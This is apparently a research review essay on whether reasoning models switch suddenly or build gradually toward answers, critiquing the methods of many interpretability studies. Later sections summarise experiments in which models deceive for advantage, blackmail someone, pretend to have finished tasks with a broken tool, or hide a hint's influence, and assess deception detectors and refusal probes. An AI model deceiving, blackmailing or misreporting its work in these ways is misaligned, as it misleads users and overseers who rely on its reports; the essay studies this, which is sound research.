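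Their second experiment comes closer to showing switches. They inserted misinformation into the reasoning of two models and, after each sentence, asked the model whether the false claim was true. The score was the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". Most traces either stayed near 0 or moved sharply to near 1. Switches would produce two clusters at fixed levels like these, but the score forces a choice between "true" and "false", and its S-shaped scale makes intermediate values less common.

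*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to compare ordinary language models with versions trained to reason. In one pair, the chance of staying in the same regime from one sentence to the next rose from 0.70 to 0.82 with reasoning training, which corresponds to an increase in the average stay from about 3.3 sentences to 5.6. The chance changed less in the other three pairs, and in one of them it fell slightly.

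The program that compresses the activations learns to place neighbouring sentences close together, which could make regimes look more lasting than they are. However, training it on sentences that weren't neighbours preserved the difference between ordinary and reasoning models, and removing the statistical model's built-in preference for staying in one regime had little effect. Shuffling the sentences made the regimes much less persistent, and they stopped improving predictions.

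These checks show that the order of the sentences matters, but they don't rule out a gradual ramp, because shuffling would destroy a ramp too. Activations that drift steadily through four equal regions over 40 sentences stay in the same region for 36 of the 39 steps between sentences, a persistence of 0.92, without any sudden switch. Comparing the results with simulated ramps would be a stronger test here too.

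## Does a model build gradually toward an answer?

Much of the case for gradual build-up rests on an averaged curve for hard questions. Boppana and colleagues compared their probe, forced answers, and a *monitor* as ways of reading a model's answer before it finishes reasoning. The monitor is a second language model that reads the reasoning so far and names the option the first model has settled on, or gives no guess. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three start inaccurate and improve at similar rates. On MMLU-Redux, an easier set that mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answers are accurate almost from the start, and the monitor catches up later. The researchers conclude that models often have the answer to an easy question before they write out the reasoning, but need the reasoning to answer hard ones.

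That conclusion may well be right, but it doesn't require the model's preference to grow gradually. Accuracy at one position in one response is either zero or one, so the curve shows only the fraction of responses in which the probe's top option already matches the final answer. If the model switched to its final answer within a single sentence in every response, but at widely varying positions, the hard questions would still produce this curve, and the model would still have needed the reasoning.

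The count also includes lucky matches. With four options, a probe that only guesses picks the eventual answer about a quarter of the time. If the probe is always right after a response settles, an accuracy of 70% means about 60% of the responses have settled, because (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. The probe for the hard questions was less accurate than this, since Boppana and colleagues had trained it on the easy set. Its errors lower the curve, and rescaling responses to a common length can stretch it.

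To compare the probe with the monitor, Boppana and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to the accuracy of each, measured the slopes in bins covering 5% of the reasoning, and averaged the difference. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on the easy set and 0.012 on the hard one. Because the slopes of successive bins add up to the total rise, the average difference depends only on where the two fitted curves start and end, as long as one method gains on the other throughout. The small value for hard questions means the probe and the monitor improved by about the same amount overall. It doesn't show whether either improved gradually or suddenly, and a quadratic couldn't follow a sudden jump anyway.

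The same work has better evidence from single responses. The probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first paragraph to the last in 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to the easy questions, and in 124 of GPT-OSS's 514. Nothing builds up during these responses. In the Python question described earlier, by contrast, a confident prediction reversed partway through.

However, the counts and both worked examples come from the easy set, and the gradual curve comes from the hard one. Boppana and colleagues did look for shifts of 20 percentage points between neighbouring paragraphs on both sets, but only to see whether the written reasoning changed course nearby. The results varied with the model and the set of questions. The individual traces are online, including those for the hard questions, so someone could check whether the probabilities at each position form two fixed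 clusters or a single cluster that moves from one position to the next.

The expectation of a steady rise has also influenced how researchers train models. PACR (Progressively Ascending Confidence Reward, 2025) rewards a model when its confidence in the correct answer rises as it reasons, on the premise that this confidence generally rises during good reasoning. Such a trend in correct responses would be weak evidence of gradual build-up, because selecting responses by their outcome tends to produce a rising average even if confidence jumps only once in each response.

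### Fifty continuations after every paragraph

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on single traces. Du and colleagues collected ten responses from three small Qwen3 models to each of 180 maths problems, ranging from primary-school exercises to competition questions. The main experiments turned off the models' *thinking* mode, in which they reason at length before answering, but the smallest model also answered some of the problems with it on. After every paragraph of every response, Du and colleagues generated 50 continuations and recorded how many ended in the same final answer as the original.

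One response to a geometry problem contains two paragraphs that look almost the same. In the first, the model writes that it may have made an error in setting up the problem. In the second, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of a point. The first paragraph didn't change the probability of the final answer, but in the second the model found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

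To find such paragraphs automatically, they divided each trace into flat segments with a method that penalizes each extra segment. They kept a boundary between segments only if the jump there was very likely to exceed 0.1 and they could attribute it to a single paragraph. Like Bigelow and colleagues' method, this one pools continuations from neighbouring positions, so it can detect smaller jumps than comparing two paragraphs could.

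The jumps are real changes in the outcome probability. Du and colleagues identified jumps using half of the continuations and checked them against the other half, and 97% to 99% held up. Only 10% to 36% of the jumps found by a simpler test, which compared one pair of neighbouring paragraphs at a time, held up. The jumps are also rare. In the smallest model without thinking, fewer than one paragraph in 40 contained one.

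Reading the text is a poor way to find sudden switches. Du and colleagues asked other language models to judge how much each paragraph mattered, and the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models they trained for the task did much better on responses with wrong answers, but still did poorly on correct ones. A researcher who aligns traces on phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" will therefore often choose a place where nothing happened.

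They also sorted the traces into six types. A probability counts as high if at least 32 of the 50 continuations reach the answer, which makes it very likely that the true value is above one half. A trace can be high throughout, never high, high at both ends with a dip in between, or high at some point but low at the end. The other two types start low and end high. The climb is *sudden* if one paragraph accounts for at least half of the distance between the lowest and highest points of the trace, and *gradual* otherwise.

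Many traces show little build-up because the probability of a correct answer is high throughout. The share of such responses rose from 24% to 61% with thinking turned on, and from 25% to 39% between the smallest and largest models. Most of the improvement came from problems that the model was already likely to solve after its first paragraph, not from solutions it found late in the response.

Wrong answers were different. Here Du and colleagues tracked the probability of the wrong answer that the model eventually gave.

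| Path to the wrong answer | Three models, thinking off | Smallest model, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 1–3% | 12.4% |
| Gradual climb | 39–46% | 59% |
| Sudden climb | 48–56% | 24% |

When the models answered without thinking, they reached wrong answers more often by a sudden climb. The climb often came in the paragraph that stated the answer, as though the model had made the answer up at the end. With thinking, gradual climbs were more than twice as common as sudden ones.

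### What counts as a gradual climb

The 59% is the best evidence so far that models build gradually toward an answer, but it seems to conflict with another finding by Du and colleagues. To measure how often traces ramp, they divided the traces again with half the usual penalty, which makes the method split too readily and should turn a ramp into a staircase. They defined a staircase as at least two successive changes in the same direction, each smaller than 0.1, that added up to 0.15 or more. Only 2.2% to 13.0% of traces contained a staircase, depending on the model and on whether they tracked the correct answer or the final one, so they concluded that ramps are a small minority.

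This is partly because a trace can count as a gradual climb without being a ramp. Suppose the probability stays at 0.05 for 50 paragraphs, then jumps to 0.35, later to 0.65 and finally to 0.95. Each jump covers a third of the rise. Since no paragraph covers half, the trace counts as a gradual climb, even though it consists of three switches. It wouldn't count as a staircase in the second test, because the jumps are too large.

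The two percentages also have different denominators, since the 59% is a share of the thinking model's wrong answers and the 13.0% is a share of all its responses. Because 61% of its responses were likely to be correct throughout, at most 39% can have been wrong, so wrong answers reached by a gradual climb make up at most 23% of all responses (59% of 39%). The 13% is not small compared with that 23%. If the staircases occurred mainly in wrong answers, ramps could account for more than half of the gradual climbs.

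The staircase test can also miss ramps. The method uses segments of at least two paragraphs, so a ramp that gains 0.08 per paragraph will mostly appear as changes of 0.16 or more, above the limit of 0.1. A ramp has to be shallower than about 0.05 per paragraph to show up reliably as a staircase, but on shallow ramps, random variation in the continuations can hide the smaller changes.

Noise makes some sudden climbs look gradual, particularly in long responses. Suppose the probability is 0.4 in the first half of a response, jumps to 0.8, and reaches 1 when the model writes its answer. The jump covers two-thirds of the true rise, so the climb should count as sudden. But the lowest of many noisy estimates will be well below 0.4, which makes the total rise look larger. I roughly calculate that the climb still counts as sudden about 70% of the time in a 20-paragraph response, but only about 55%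 of the time in a 300-paragraph one. The thinking model's responses to competition problems had a median of about 300 paragraphs, so noise probably explains some, though not all, of its excess of gradual climbs.

The method for finding jumps can't settle the question, because it describes every trace as a series of flat segments. When Du and colleagues simulated ramps, it attributed the change to a single paragraph in 81% of those lasting five paragraphs and 67% of those lasting ten. They call this the method's main failure. It matters less in longer responses. In a response of 300 paragraphs, a change that takes five is less than 2% of the total, which is close enough to a switch for most purposes. Responses to the primary-school problems had a median of 11 to 15 paragraphs, so the same change would take up a third or more of a typical response.

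There is also some slow drift between the jumps. A test for a trend within segments was positive in 10.6% to 15.2% of them, compared with the 5% expected by chance if the segments were flat. Bigelow and colleagues found a similar pattern in shorter responses, with a few sharp changes separated by long stretches that were flat or drifted slowly.

By this criterion, then, the thinking model doesn't usually reach a wrong answer through a single decisive switch. The evidence doesn't show whether it usually gets there by a ramp or by several moderate switches. A more direct test would be to fit a ramping model and a model with several switches to the same continuations, as Latimer and colleagues did for neurons with a ramping model and a one-switch model. The counts of continuations follow a known distribution, so the comparison would avoid the argument over spike noise.

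The build-up can disappear when the prompt suggests an answer. In a further experiment, Du and colleagues gave the smallest model 100 personal stories from an online forum and asked whether each author was in the wrong. The forum's users had mostly said yes. In 58% of the responses, at least one sentence changed the probability of the final verdict by more than 0.1. When the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. Only 15% of responses then contained such a sentence, although the model wrote about as much reasoning as before.

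### Forced answers that jump

Confidence changes more abruptly when models are forced to answer partway through their reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) interrupted three models after every sentence and recorded the probability of the most likely answer, whichever answer that was. They rescaled each trace so that 0 was the model's confidence before reasoning and 1 was its confidence at the end. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on a set of maths problems, most values were close to 0 or 1. They define the *commitment boundary* as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence.

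By that definition every trace has a boundary, even a steady ramp or a random walk, so finding one isn't evidence of a switch. The evidence is how large the biggest rise is compared with the others. In 3,119 traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, while in a random walk with 30 to 50 normally distributed changes, it is only about 1.2 times the second largest. A steady ramp in log odds could also produce a ratio of 4.6, because probability is an S-shaped function of log odds. But the log odds would have to rise by about 3.4 per sentence, multiplying the odds by 30 each time, so the change would be over within a few sentences.

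Scalena and colleagues got this result after dropping responses in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and those in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Every remaining response therefore shows a substantial rise in confidence, but that rise need not happen in one sentence.

Forced answers are also likely to jump on problems like these. In the earlier long multiplication example, the model can't state the result until it has finished the calculation, even if its continuations would nearly always reach the right result. Du and colleagues used continuations and Scalena and colleagues used forced answers, which may be one reason they found such different amounts of gradual change.

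The position of the boundary depended strongly on the model. Google's Gemma model typically reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. An average over both models would rise in two stages even if neither model's own curve did. Before the boundary, many GPT-OSS-20B responses passed through other answers with moderately high confidence. These responses were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens versus 306). Different responses to the same problem tended to pass through the same wrong answers.

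To test whether the reasoning after the boundary still affects the answer, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in it. When they altered 20% of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 95% of cases. When they cut the reasoning off at the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in only 61%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because only in the first test did the model have intact earlier reasoning to check the altered numbers against. When they altered half of the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28% of cases, so the text there can influence the answer, at least when it contains errors.

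### How often the answer changes

Counting how often a model changes its answer is simpler than measuring its confidence. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made each model give an answer after every sentence it wrote, and counted how often that answer differed from the previous one. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model they tested, the answer changed in only 32% of responses. In those responses, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

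The 32% is itself an average over very different tasks. The model's answer changed in about 1% of responses when it had to choose which software tool to use, and in about 77% when it had to work out a number. The claim that models decide early therefore describes the first task well and the second badly. Choosing a tool usually takes little reasoning, so the forced answer matches the final one from the beginning.

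These percentages also depend on smoothing. Forced answers often change for a sentence or two and then change back, so Datta and colleagues count a new answer only after it has lasted for a set number of sentences. On the numerical problems, this reduced the average number of changes per response from 7.2 to 1.6 for Qwen3-4B, and from 13.0 to 2.4 for GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort. The smoothed traces look like one or two clean switches, even though the raw answers often change back and forth.

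Datta and colleagues treat the flicker as noise and attribute it to fluctuations at individual tokens and sensitivity to the nearby text. But as in the maze experiment, a slight drift in the probabilities can also make two nearly equal answers swap ranks. Recording only the top answer isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Researchers can also get different results for when a model commits to an answer, even from the same response. Suppose the model must choose between answers A and B, and eventually chooses A. The forced probability of A is 0.3 for the first nine sentences and rises to 0.6 at sentence 10. It dips to 0.45 at sentence 20, returns to 0.6 at sentence 21, and jumps to 0.95 at sentence 30, where it stays.

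| Definition of commitment | Sentence |
|---|---|
| A new answer has lasted three sentences, and no later change lasts that long | 12 |
| The top answer changes for the last time | 21 |
| Confidence makes its largest rise | 30 |
| The final answer reaches 88% and stays on top from then on | 30 |

The first definition follows the smoothing by Datta and colleagues, with a three-sentence requirement. The second is from Okcu and colleagues' maze experiment, and the third is the commitment boundary. All four definitions are reasonable, but they can't all mark the moment the model decided, so it makes little sense to compare the position of commitment across studies unless they use the same definition. Datta and colleagues found that about half of the reasoning came after the last change of answer, and Okcu and colleagues found that the preferred move typically settled about halfway through. This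 agreement is probably partly a coincidence, because the position varied so much between tasks and models.

### Just before the answer appears

Zhang and colleagues used the last definition in the table. They gave Qwen3-4B small arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it fill in a template that ended with the verdict. At every token they calculated the log odds of the two verdicts. The preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared.

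Those averages hide two different patterns. In the three versions of the even-or-odd task, the means were 17 to 20 tokens but the medians were 9 or 10, because a few responses settled much earlier than the rest and pulled the mean up. The mean of 31 comes from another task, in which the model had to say which of two sums was larger. The median there was 36 among the correct responses, and the verdict came after an average of about 37 tokens. In most of these responses, the model favoured its eventual answer almost from the first token. Some of its early preferences were wrong, and 8 of the 64 responses settled on an incorrect verdict before stating it.

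The difference between the tasks makes sense because a glance at the numbers is often enough to guess which sum is larger, but a guess about whether four numbers have an even sum is no better than chance until the parity of all four is known. The template also had the model write the total, then the word "even" or "odd", and then the verdict. A lead of ten tokens therefore starts roughly at the total, which determines the verdict.

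In a second run with stricter templates, the average lead was only 3.5 to 4.7 tokens in the even-or-odd versions and 13.7 in the comparison task. If the stricter templates used the same lines, a lead of about four tokens would start only at the word "even" or "odd", when a person reading along would also know the answer. Zhang and colleagues caution against treating any particular lead as a general property of the model.

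The preference often swung strongly back and forth before it settled. In the even-or-odd versions, the leading verdict changed an average of two to seven times. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stopped at the first token where the log odds exceeded 2 in either direction and the same verdict had led for three tokens in a row. If the preference built up steadily, the leading verdict at that point should usually be the final one. It matched the final verdict only 51% to 52% of the time in the even-or-odd versions, which is about chance, and 95% of the time in the comparison task.

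This is good evidence against a steady climb in the even-or-odd task. Log odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 88%, so the model often strongly favored one verdict and then gave the other. Random sampling can't explain these reversals, because the model always wrote its most likely token. But the log odds depend on which continuations a researcher scores as "yes" and "no". Early in the template both are very unlikely, so a large ratio between them may mean little.

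### Adding up evidence in the text

Gradual accumulation should be easiest to find in a task that requires it, such as the letter-counting task of Xue and colleagues. In that task, the running difference between the two counts changes by at most one with each letter, but the answer it supports can change suddenly.

In the standard condition, 22 of the 40 letters were of one kind and 18 of the other. If they come in random order, the chance that the more common letter leads from the first letter to the last is (22 − 18)/40, or 10%. A model that kept a perfect running difference and always named the leader would therefore be tied or wrong at some point in 90% of the series. Its forced answers would switch several times, so someone who recorded only those might conclude that it wasn't accumulating anything. The average of the running difference over many series would rise in a straight line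 by 0.1 per letter, although individual series wander several letters to either side of it.

At least in the examples that Xue and colleagues examined closely, the models relied on counts they had written down. So some of the accumulation happens in the visible text, and it can be gradual even if the activations that represent the answer change suddenly at the end. A monkey has no written record, so it is harder to avoid asking whether a hidden quantity accumulates in LIP.

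Addition problems also help show how much depends on the text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* examines Olmo-3 at three successive training stages on sums of up to six digits. The intermediate quantities are known exactly because each column either carries a 1 to the next or doesn't. Probes could decode these carries from the activations about equally well at the first and last stages, even at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

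The readable carry didn't seem to control the answer. One experiment swapped part of the activations between pairs of problems that had opposite carries in one column. If the model used that part as its carry, one digit of the answer should have changed and the others stayed the same. The predicted change happened in 1.6% of pairs at the first stage and 12.5% at the last. A cruder swap never produced the predicted answer. The experiment may have changed the wrong part of the activations, but in general a probe can follow a quantity that rises gradually, or switches suddenly, without the answer depending on it.

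The written reasoning had a clearer effect. All three versions of the model were more accurate when they continued from reasoning written by the fully trained one. Another test blocked the fully trained model's attention to two passages, the one where it had worked out a carry and the one where it had then used it. This changed the affected digit more often than blocking two random passages did. Blocking only the passage that used the carry made little difference, probably because the model could recover the carry from the passage before it.

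Addition also shows how one process can look gradual or sudden, depending on the measure. Suppose a model works through an addition problem with a six-digit answer column by column, and can state each digit as soon as it has written it down. The share of correct digits in its forced answer rises in six jumps spread over the response, which looks almost gradual. But the answer as a whole is wrong until the model has written the last digit, so its accuracy jumps only once.

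## Does a model build gradually toward refusal or deception?

Given the same prompt, a model can often either deceive or be honest, or either refuse or comply, without having to calculate anything first. Researchers can therefore look for the point in a response where the outcome is settled.

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava looked for that place on a large scale. They put four reasoning models in five situations where misleading someone is advantageous, and sampled responses from each starting state until they had one honest and one deceptive response. They collected 100,000 responses, half honest and half deceptive.

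| Situation | The model's role | What counts as deception |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | plays cards face down and announces their rank | a card that doesn't match the announced rank |
| Maze | guides an explorer and is paid for each instruction | a move that isn't on a shortest path |
| Investment | advises a client and earns commission | recommending the worst product, which pays the most commission |
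| Used car | answers a buyer's questions | concealing a defect it knows about |
| Job offer | replies to a written offer | claiming a better offer that doesn't exist |

The rules of each situation determine whether a response is labelled deceptive, so nobody has to judge it. The prompts never tell the model to deceive, but they supply a motive, and the car and job prompts list concealment or a false claim among the permitted actions. In the maze, an honest mistake also counts as deception, as Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge. Shkolnikov argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) that acting out a goal the prompt has given to a character doesn't show that the model itself has that goal. These experiments can show when a deceptive outcome becomes likely, but not whether the model intends to deceive.

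Merrill and Srivastava cut each response off at the end of a sentence, generated 50 continuations and measured the share that ended in deception. They defined a commitment point as a sentence that raised this share by more than 0.3 or, for honest responses, lowered it by more than 0.3. The three models called R1-Distill below learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Deceptive responses with such a rise | Honest responses with such a fall | Average position of the first rise |
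|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% | 57.3% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% | 65.7% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% | 58.4% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% | 66.5% |

Sudden changes are common, but in three of the four models most deceptive responses don't contain one. Even in the responses that do, a rise of 0.3 may be only part of the total increase. If the probability of deception starts at 0.2 and ends at 1, a rise of 0.3 is less than half of that increase.

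### Responses without a commitment point

Some responses may have no commitment point because the outcome was nearly settled from the start. If 80% of the continuations from the prompt alone are deceptive, the probability of deception has to rise by only 0.2 in a deceptive response but fall by 0.8 in an honest one. This could explain why, in the job situation, only 7.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive responses had a sudden rise, while 81.6% of its honest responses had a sudden fall. For Qwen-7B in the maze, the figures were 81.8% and 1.6%, which would make sense if deception was unlikely at the start. The share of responses with a commitment point therefore depends on the starting probability as well as on how suddenly the model changes.

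Other responses may change in several smaller jumps or in a true ramp. If a probability rises from 0.2 to 1 in four jumps of 0.2, or by 0.02 per sentence, no single change passes the threshold. These smaller changes are hard to count because many of them could be noise. About two-thirds of the cases with a change above 0.1 fall between 0.1 and 0.2, but with 50 continuations the difference between two neighbouring estimates can have a standard error of 0.1.

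The search may also have missed some jumps. Testing every sentence was impractical, so Merrill and Srivastava tested 14 or 15 places per response, although responses averaged between 43 and 70 sentences, depending on the model. They began with a *binary search*. If fewer than half of the continuations from the middle of the response were deceptive, the search moved to the second half, and otherwise to the first. It kept halving until it found a place where the share of deceptive continuations passed half. Then, in each of eight rounds, the program found the largest rise between neighbouring tested places and tested the midpoint between them.

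This search is efficient at finding one large, lasting jump, but it can miss temporary changes. Suppose that in a response of 40 sentences the probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at sentence 10, falls back to 0.2 at sentence 15 and jumps to 0.9 at sentence 30. The search tests sentence 20, finds 0.2 and moves to the second half. It will find the jump at sentence 30 but may never test the sentences around the first jump, in which case the published position of the first commitment point would be too late. If the later rise happened in small steps instead, the response would seem to have no commitment point.

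The search also makes it hard to say how much of the total change happens suddenly, because it concentrates on places with large rises and so doesn't test a fair sample of sentences. Merrill and Srivastava report that the probability often stays flat for long stretches, but the search leaves many of those stretches largely untested. False jumps are a smaller worry, since noise would produce one in only about 2% of responses even if the probability stayed at 0.5 throughout.

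They did test every sentence in 100 short responses from the card game, using 100 continuations each time. With only 50 of those continuations, they still found 94.4% of the large jumps to within one sentence, compared with 74.0% with 10. This check is somewhat generous, since the 50 continuations are half of the set they are compared with. It also measures only sampling error, not how many jumps the search would have missed.

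### What happens at a commitment point

People can usually see the change in the text. Merrill and Srivastava showed workers short extracts from 100 deceptive responses. Each extract ended just before or just after the commitment sentence. A majority of workers predicted deception for 26.1% of the extracts that ended before the sentence and 78.7% of those that ended after it. In many responses, the jump seems to come when the model writes down what it is going to do.

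Macar and colleagues found something similar when they resampled responses in which models decide to blackmail someone. Sentences that formed a plan had a relatively large effect on the outcome. Sentences about the model's own survival had very little effect, and the model often dropped them when it wrote that part again.

The sentence doesn't show that the model had already decided. Shkolnikov explains why with a guessing game in which a model is told to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". If the software always picks the most probable token until someone asks for the number, every repetition of the game reaches that question in the same state. Sampling the answer at random can then give different numbers in different repetitions, so the model can't have chosen one earlier.

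The same reasoning applies to deception. Suppose 40% of continuations sampled from just before a sentence are deceptive, and 90% of those sampled from just after it are. The continuations sampled from before the sentence all began with the same text and the same activations, so that state did not determine whether the model would deceive. The model had some tendency to deceive, and the sentence it sampled then made deception much more likely.

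### How far the jumps spread out

If the jumps came at about the same place in every response, an average would show them clearly. Merrill and Srivastava don't report how much the positions vary, but we can estimate this from the confidence interval for Qwen-7B, as follows.

Of the 12,508 deceptive responses from this model, 58.2%, or about 7,280, had a commitment point. The average position was 66.5% of the way through the reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 66.0% to 67.0%. Such an interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean, so the standard error is 0.5/1.96, or 0.255 percentage points. The standard deviation is therefore

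0.255 × √7,280 ≈ 22 percentage points of the response's length

Because the published interval is rounded, the true standard deviation could be from about 20 to 24 percentage points. If the jump positions followed a normal distribution, the share of responses that had jumped would rise from 10% to 90% over about 56% of the response's length (2.56 × 22). The distribution can't be exactly normal, since no jump comes after the response ends, but the rise should still take up roughly half of the response.

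So even if each of these responses switched from honest to deceptive in a single sentence, their average would change gradually over about half of the reasoning. If each response instead changed gradually, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the change in the average would take barely any longer.

Most of the spread is within each of the five situations rather than between them. The same calculation gives standard deviations of about 20 to 29 points within each situation, while the five situations' average positions have a standard deviation of only about 3. Plotting each situation separately would therefore still produce five gradual curves.

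### Sudden changes can be predictable

The chance of a switch (the hazard rate) can rise gradually even when the switch itself is sudden, so earlier activations might still help to predict it.

Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to recognise commitment points from the model's activations and from its *attention*, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. They trained on four situations and tested on the fifth. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random commitment sentence above a random other sentence. The best classifier for each model scored between 0.71 and 0.76. The best classifier that used only the words scored 0.54, little better than chance.

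These results show that the change has a recognisable internal pattern that carries over to new situations. They are weaker evidence that the change can be predicted, because the classifiers were also given the commitment sentence, whereas a forecast would have to use only the text before it.

The scores are also too low for a reliable alarm. If the classifier's outputs follow two normal distributions of equal width and the score is 0.75, a threshold that catches half of the commitment sentences also flags about 17% of the others. In a response with one commitment sentence and 39 others, that is six or seven false alarms.

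In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) made a stronger claim about prediction. They gave a model, Qwen3-14B, tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The model could report the problem or pretend to have finished. They call the first step that reveals its choice the "decisive step". Their detector, which averages activations over the steps before the decisive one, distinguished honest from deceptive runs with a score of 89.4%, where 50% is chance. The detector scored 90.4% when they removed the last seven steps before the decisive one.

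They also concluded that information about deception "emerges gradually". This rests on an average. They applied the detectors to the first step, then to the first two, and so on, and the mean score rose from 51.2% after one step to 80.0% after ten. But sudden switches could produce the same rise. If the detector can't distinguish a deceptive run from an honest one until the run switches, and always can afterwards, then

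score = 50% + half of the share of deceptive runs that have switched

A rise from 51.2% to 80.0% would then mean that the share had grown from about 2% to 60%, with no gradual change in any run. The detector also uses a running mean, which makes a sudden change look gradual.

The set of runs also changes, since only runs with at least ten steps before the decisive one contribute to the last figure. At eleven steps, most of the detectors fell back to about chance. One more step should make little difference to a signal that has built up over ten, so the fall probably has more to do with which runs were long enough to include. Li and colleagues could settle the question by plotting the detector's score for individual runs, using each step's activations separately.

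### Responses that drift or go back and forth

The best evidence for gradual change in this area comes from cases where a model uses a hint without saying so. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor preferred it. They picked 40 responses in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, and generated 100 continuations from each point.

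As they kept more of the reasoning, the share of continuations that gave the hinted answer rose, "usually gradually rather than spiking" at one sentence. They plotted ten of the responses individually, so the gradual rise isn't only a result of averaging. They suggest that the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint.

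A response that omits what influenced it is misleading in a sense, but the omission isn't a choice to lie. The procedure also differs from ordinary resampling, because the model wrote the reasoning with the hint in the prompt and continued it with the hint removed. The curves show how much bias the text had accumulated by each sentence. With the hint still in the prompt, the model may have been likely to give the hinted answer from the beginning.

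Responses can also change direction several times. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as whether to admit that a colleague did the work your manager has just praised, and the models recommended an honest or a deceptive option. For one small model, they took cases where its answer before reasoning differed from its final one, and forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning.

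The forced answers often moved back and forth between the two options. They changed more often in responses that ended in a deceptive recommendation, and the model stayed with the honest option for longer at a time. Neither a single switch nor a single steady ramp can explain this. Yuan and colleagues think deceptive answers are less stable states, which small disturbances can easily overturn. In support of this, they found that rewording the question, sampling again or adding noise to the activations reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

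Part of the difference may simply be that deceptive answers tend to be close calls, so almost any disturbance will reverse more of them than of honest ones. The models did favour honesty in about 80% of cases before reasoning. Comparing honest and deceptive answers that started with equal confidence would help to separate the two explanations. A small drift around 50% could also look like a series of switches, as in the maze experiment.

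### When a response settles on refusal

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, first asked whether reasoning affects refusal. They gave four models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests and generated five pieces of reasoning for each request, then five replies for each piece of reasoning. One of the four models, GPT-OSS-20B, also scored all the replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

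For R1-Distill Llama-8B, the scores for a single request had an average standard deviation of 0.212, which fell to 0.108 when the reasoning was also the same. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the outcome is almost certain once the model has finished reasoning. But 0.045 is already very small, which means that for most requests the outcome is the same whatever the model writes in its reasoning, and there is no build-up during the reasoning to explain.

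To find where in the reasoning the outcome is settled, the researchers kept only requests that sometimes led to refusal and sometimes to compliance, but for which each piece of reasoning almost always led to the same outcome. They drew 32 such requests per model and generated 10 continuations after each sentence of the reasoning. Selecting requests this way fixes both ends of the averaged curve, because the outcome has to be very uncertain at the start and nearly certain at the end. Only the shape in between is informative, and it describes an unusual minority of requests.

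For Llama-8B, the average uncertainty dropped sharply near the beginning and stayed low. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell more gradually. The researchers measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the scores. If every reply scores 0 or 1, raising the chance of refusal from 50% to 80% lowers the standard deviation only from 0.5 to 0.4, while raising the chance from 80% to 100% lowers it to zero. A steady rise in probability would therefore produce a curve that falls slowly at first, so the early drop for Llama-8B is fairly strong evidence that these outcomes were settled quickly.

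The researchers also plotted individual responses to three requests per model. Many of Llama-8B's responses settled after the first sentence, while GPT-OSS-20B's seemed to change more gradually. But with only 10 continuations, the difference between two neighbouring estimates can easily be off by 0.2, so a few moderate jumps would look much like a ramp. Merrill and Srivastava found sudden falls in 71% of GPT-OSS-20B's honest responses, so it doesn't make every kind of decision gradually.

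A further test confirmed that the first sentence can strongly affect whether the model refuses. The researchers took opening sentences that Llama-8B had written and generated 15 continuations from each. In several cases, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to opposite outcomes, with refusal every time after one and almost complete compliance after the other. The first sentence doesn't always settle the outcome, since other openings had average scores between about 0.3 and 0.6.

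The same sentences had broadly similar effects on Qwen-7B, which learned from the same larger model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that models trained by imitation may copy the form of deliberation without its function. GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, but it is also larger, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

### Deciding to refuse and starting a refusal

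Refusals tend to begin with standard phrases, such as an apology, and the activations just before a reply help determine its first few words. A probe that predicts refusal from those activations may only be detecting the upcoming apology. In that case, its prediction would be weak evidence of when the outcome was settled.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal probe's score through the reasoning of several models, rescaling every response to a length of 100. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the average score rose gradually, stayed high for a while, and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens. They interpret the drop as a change of intention from refusing to complying.

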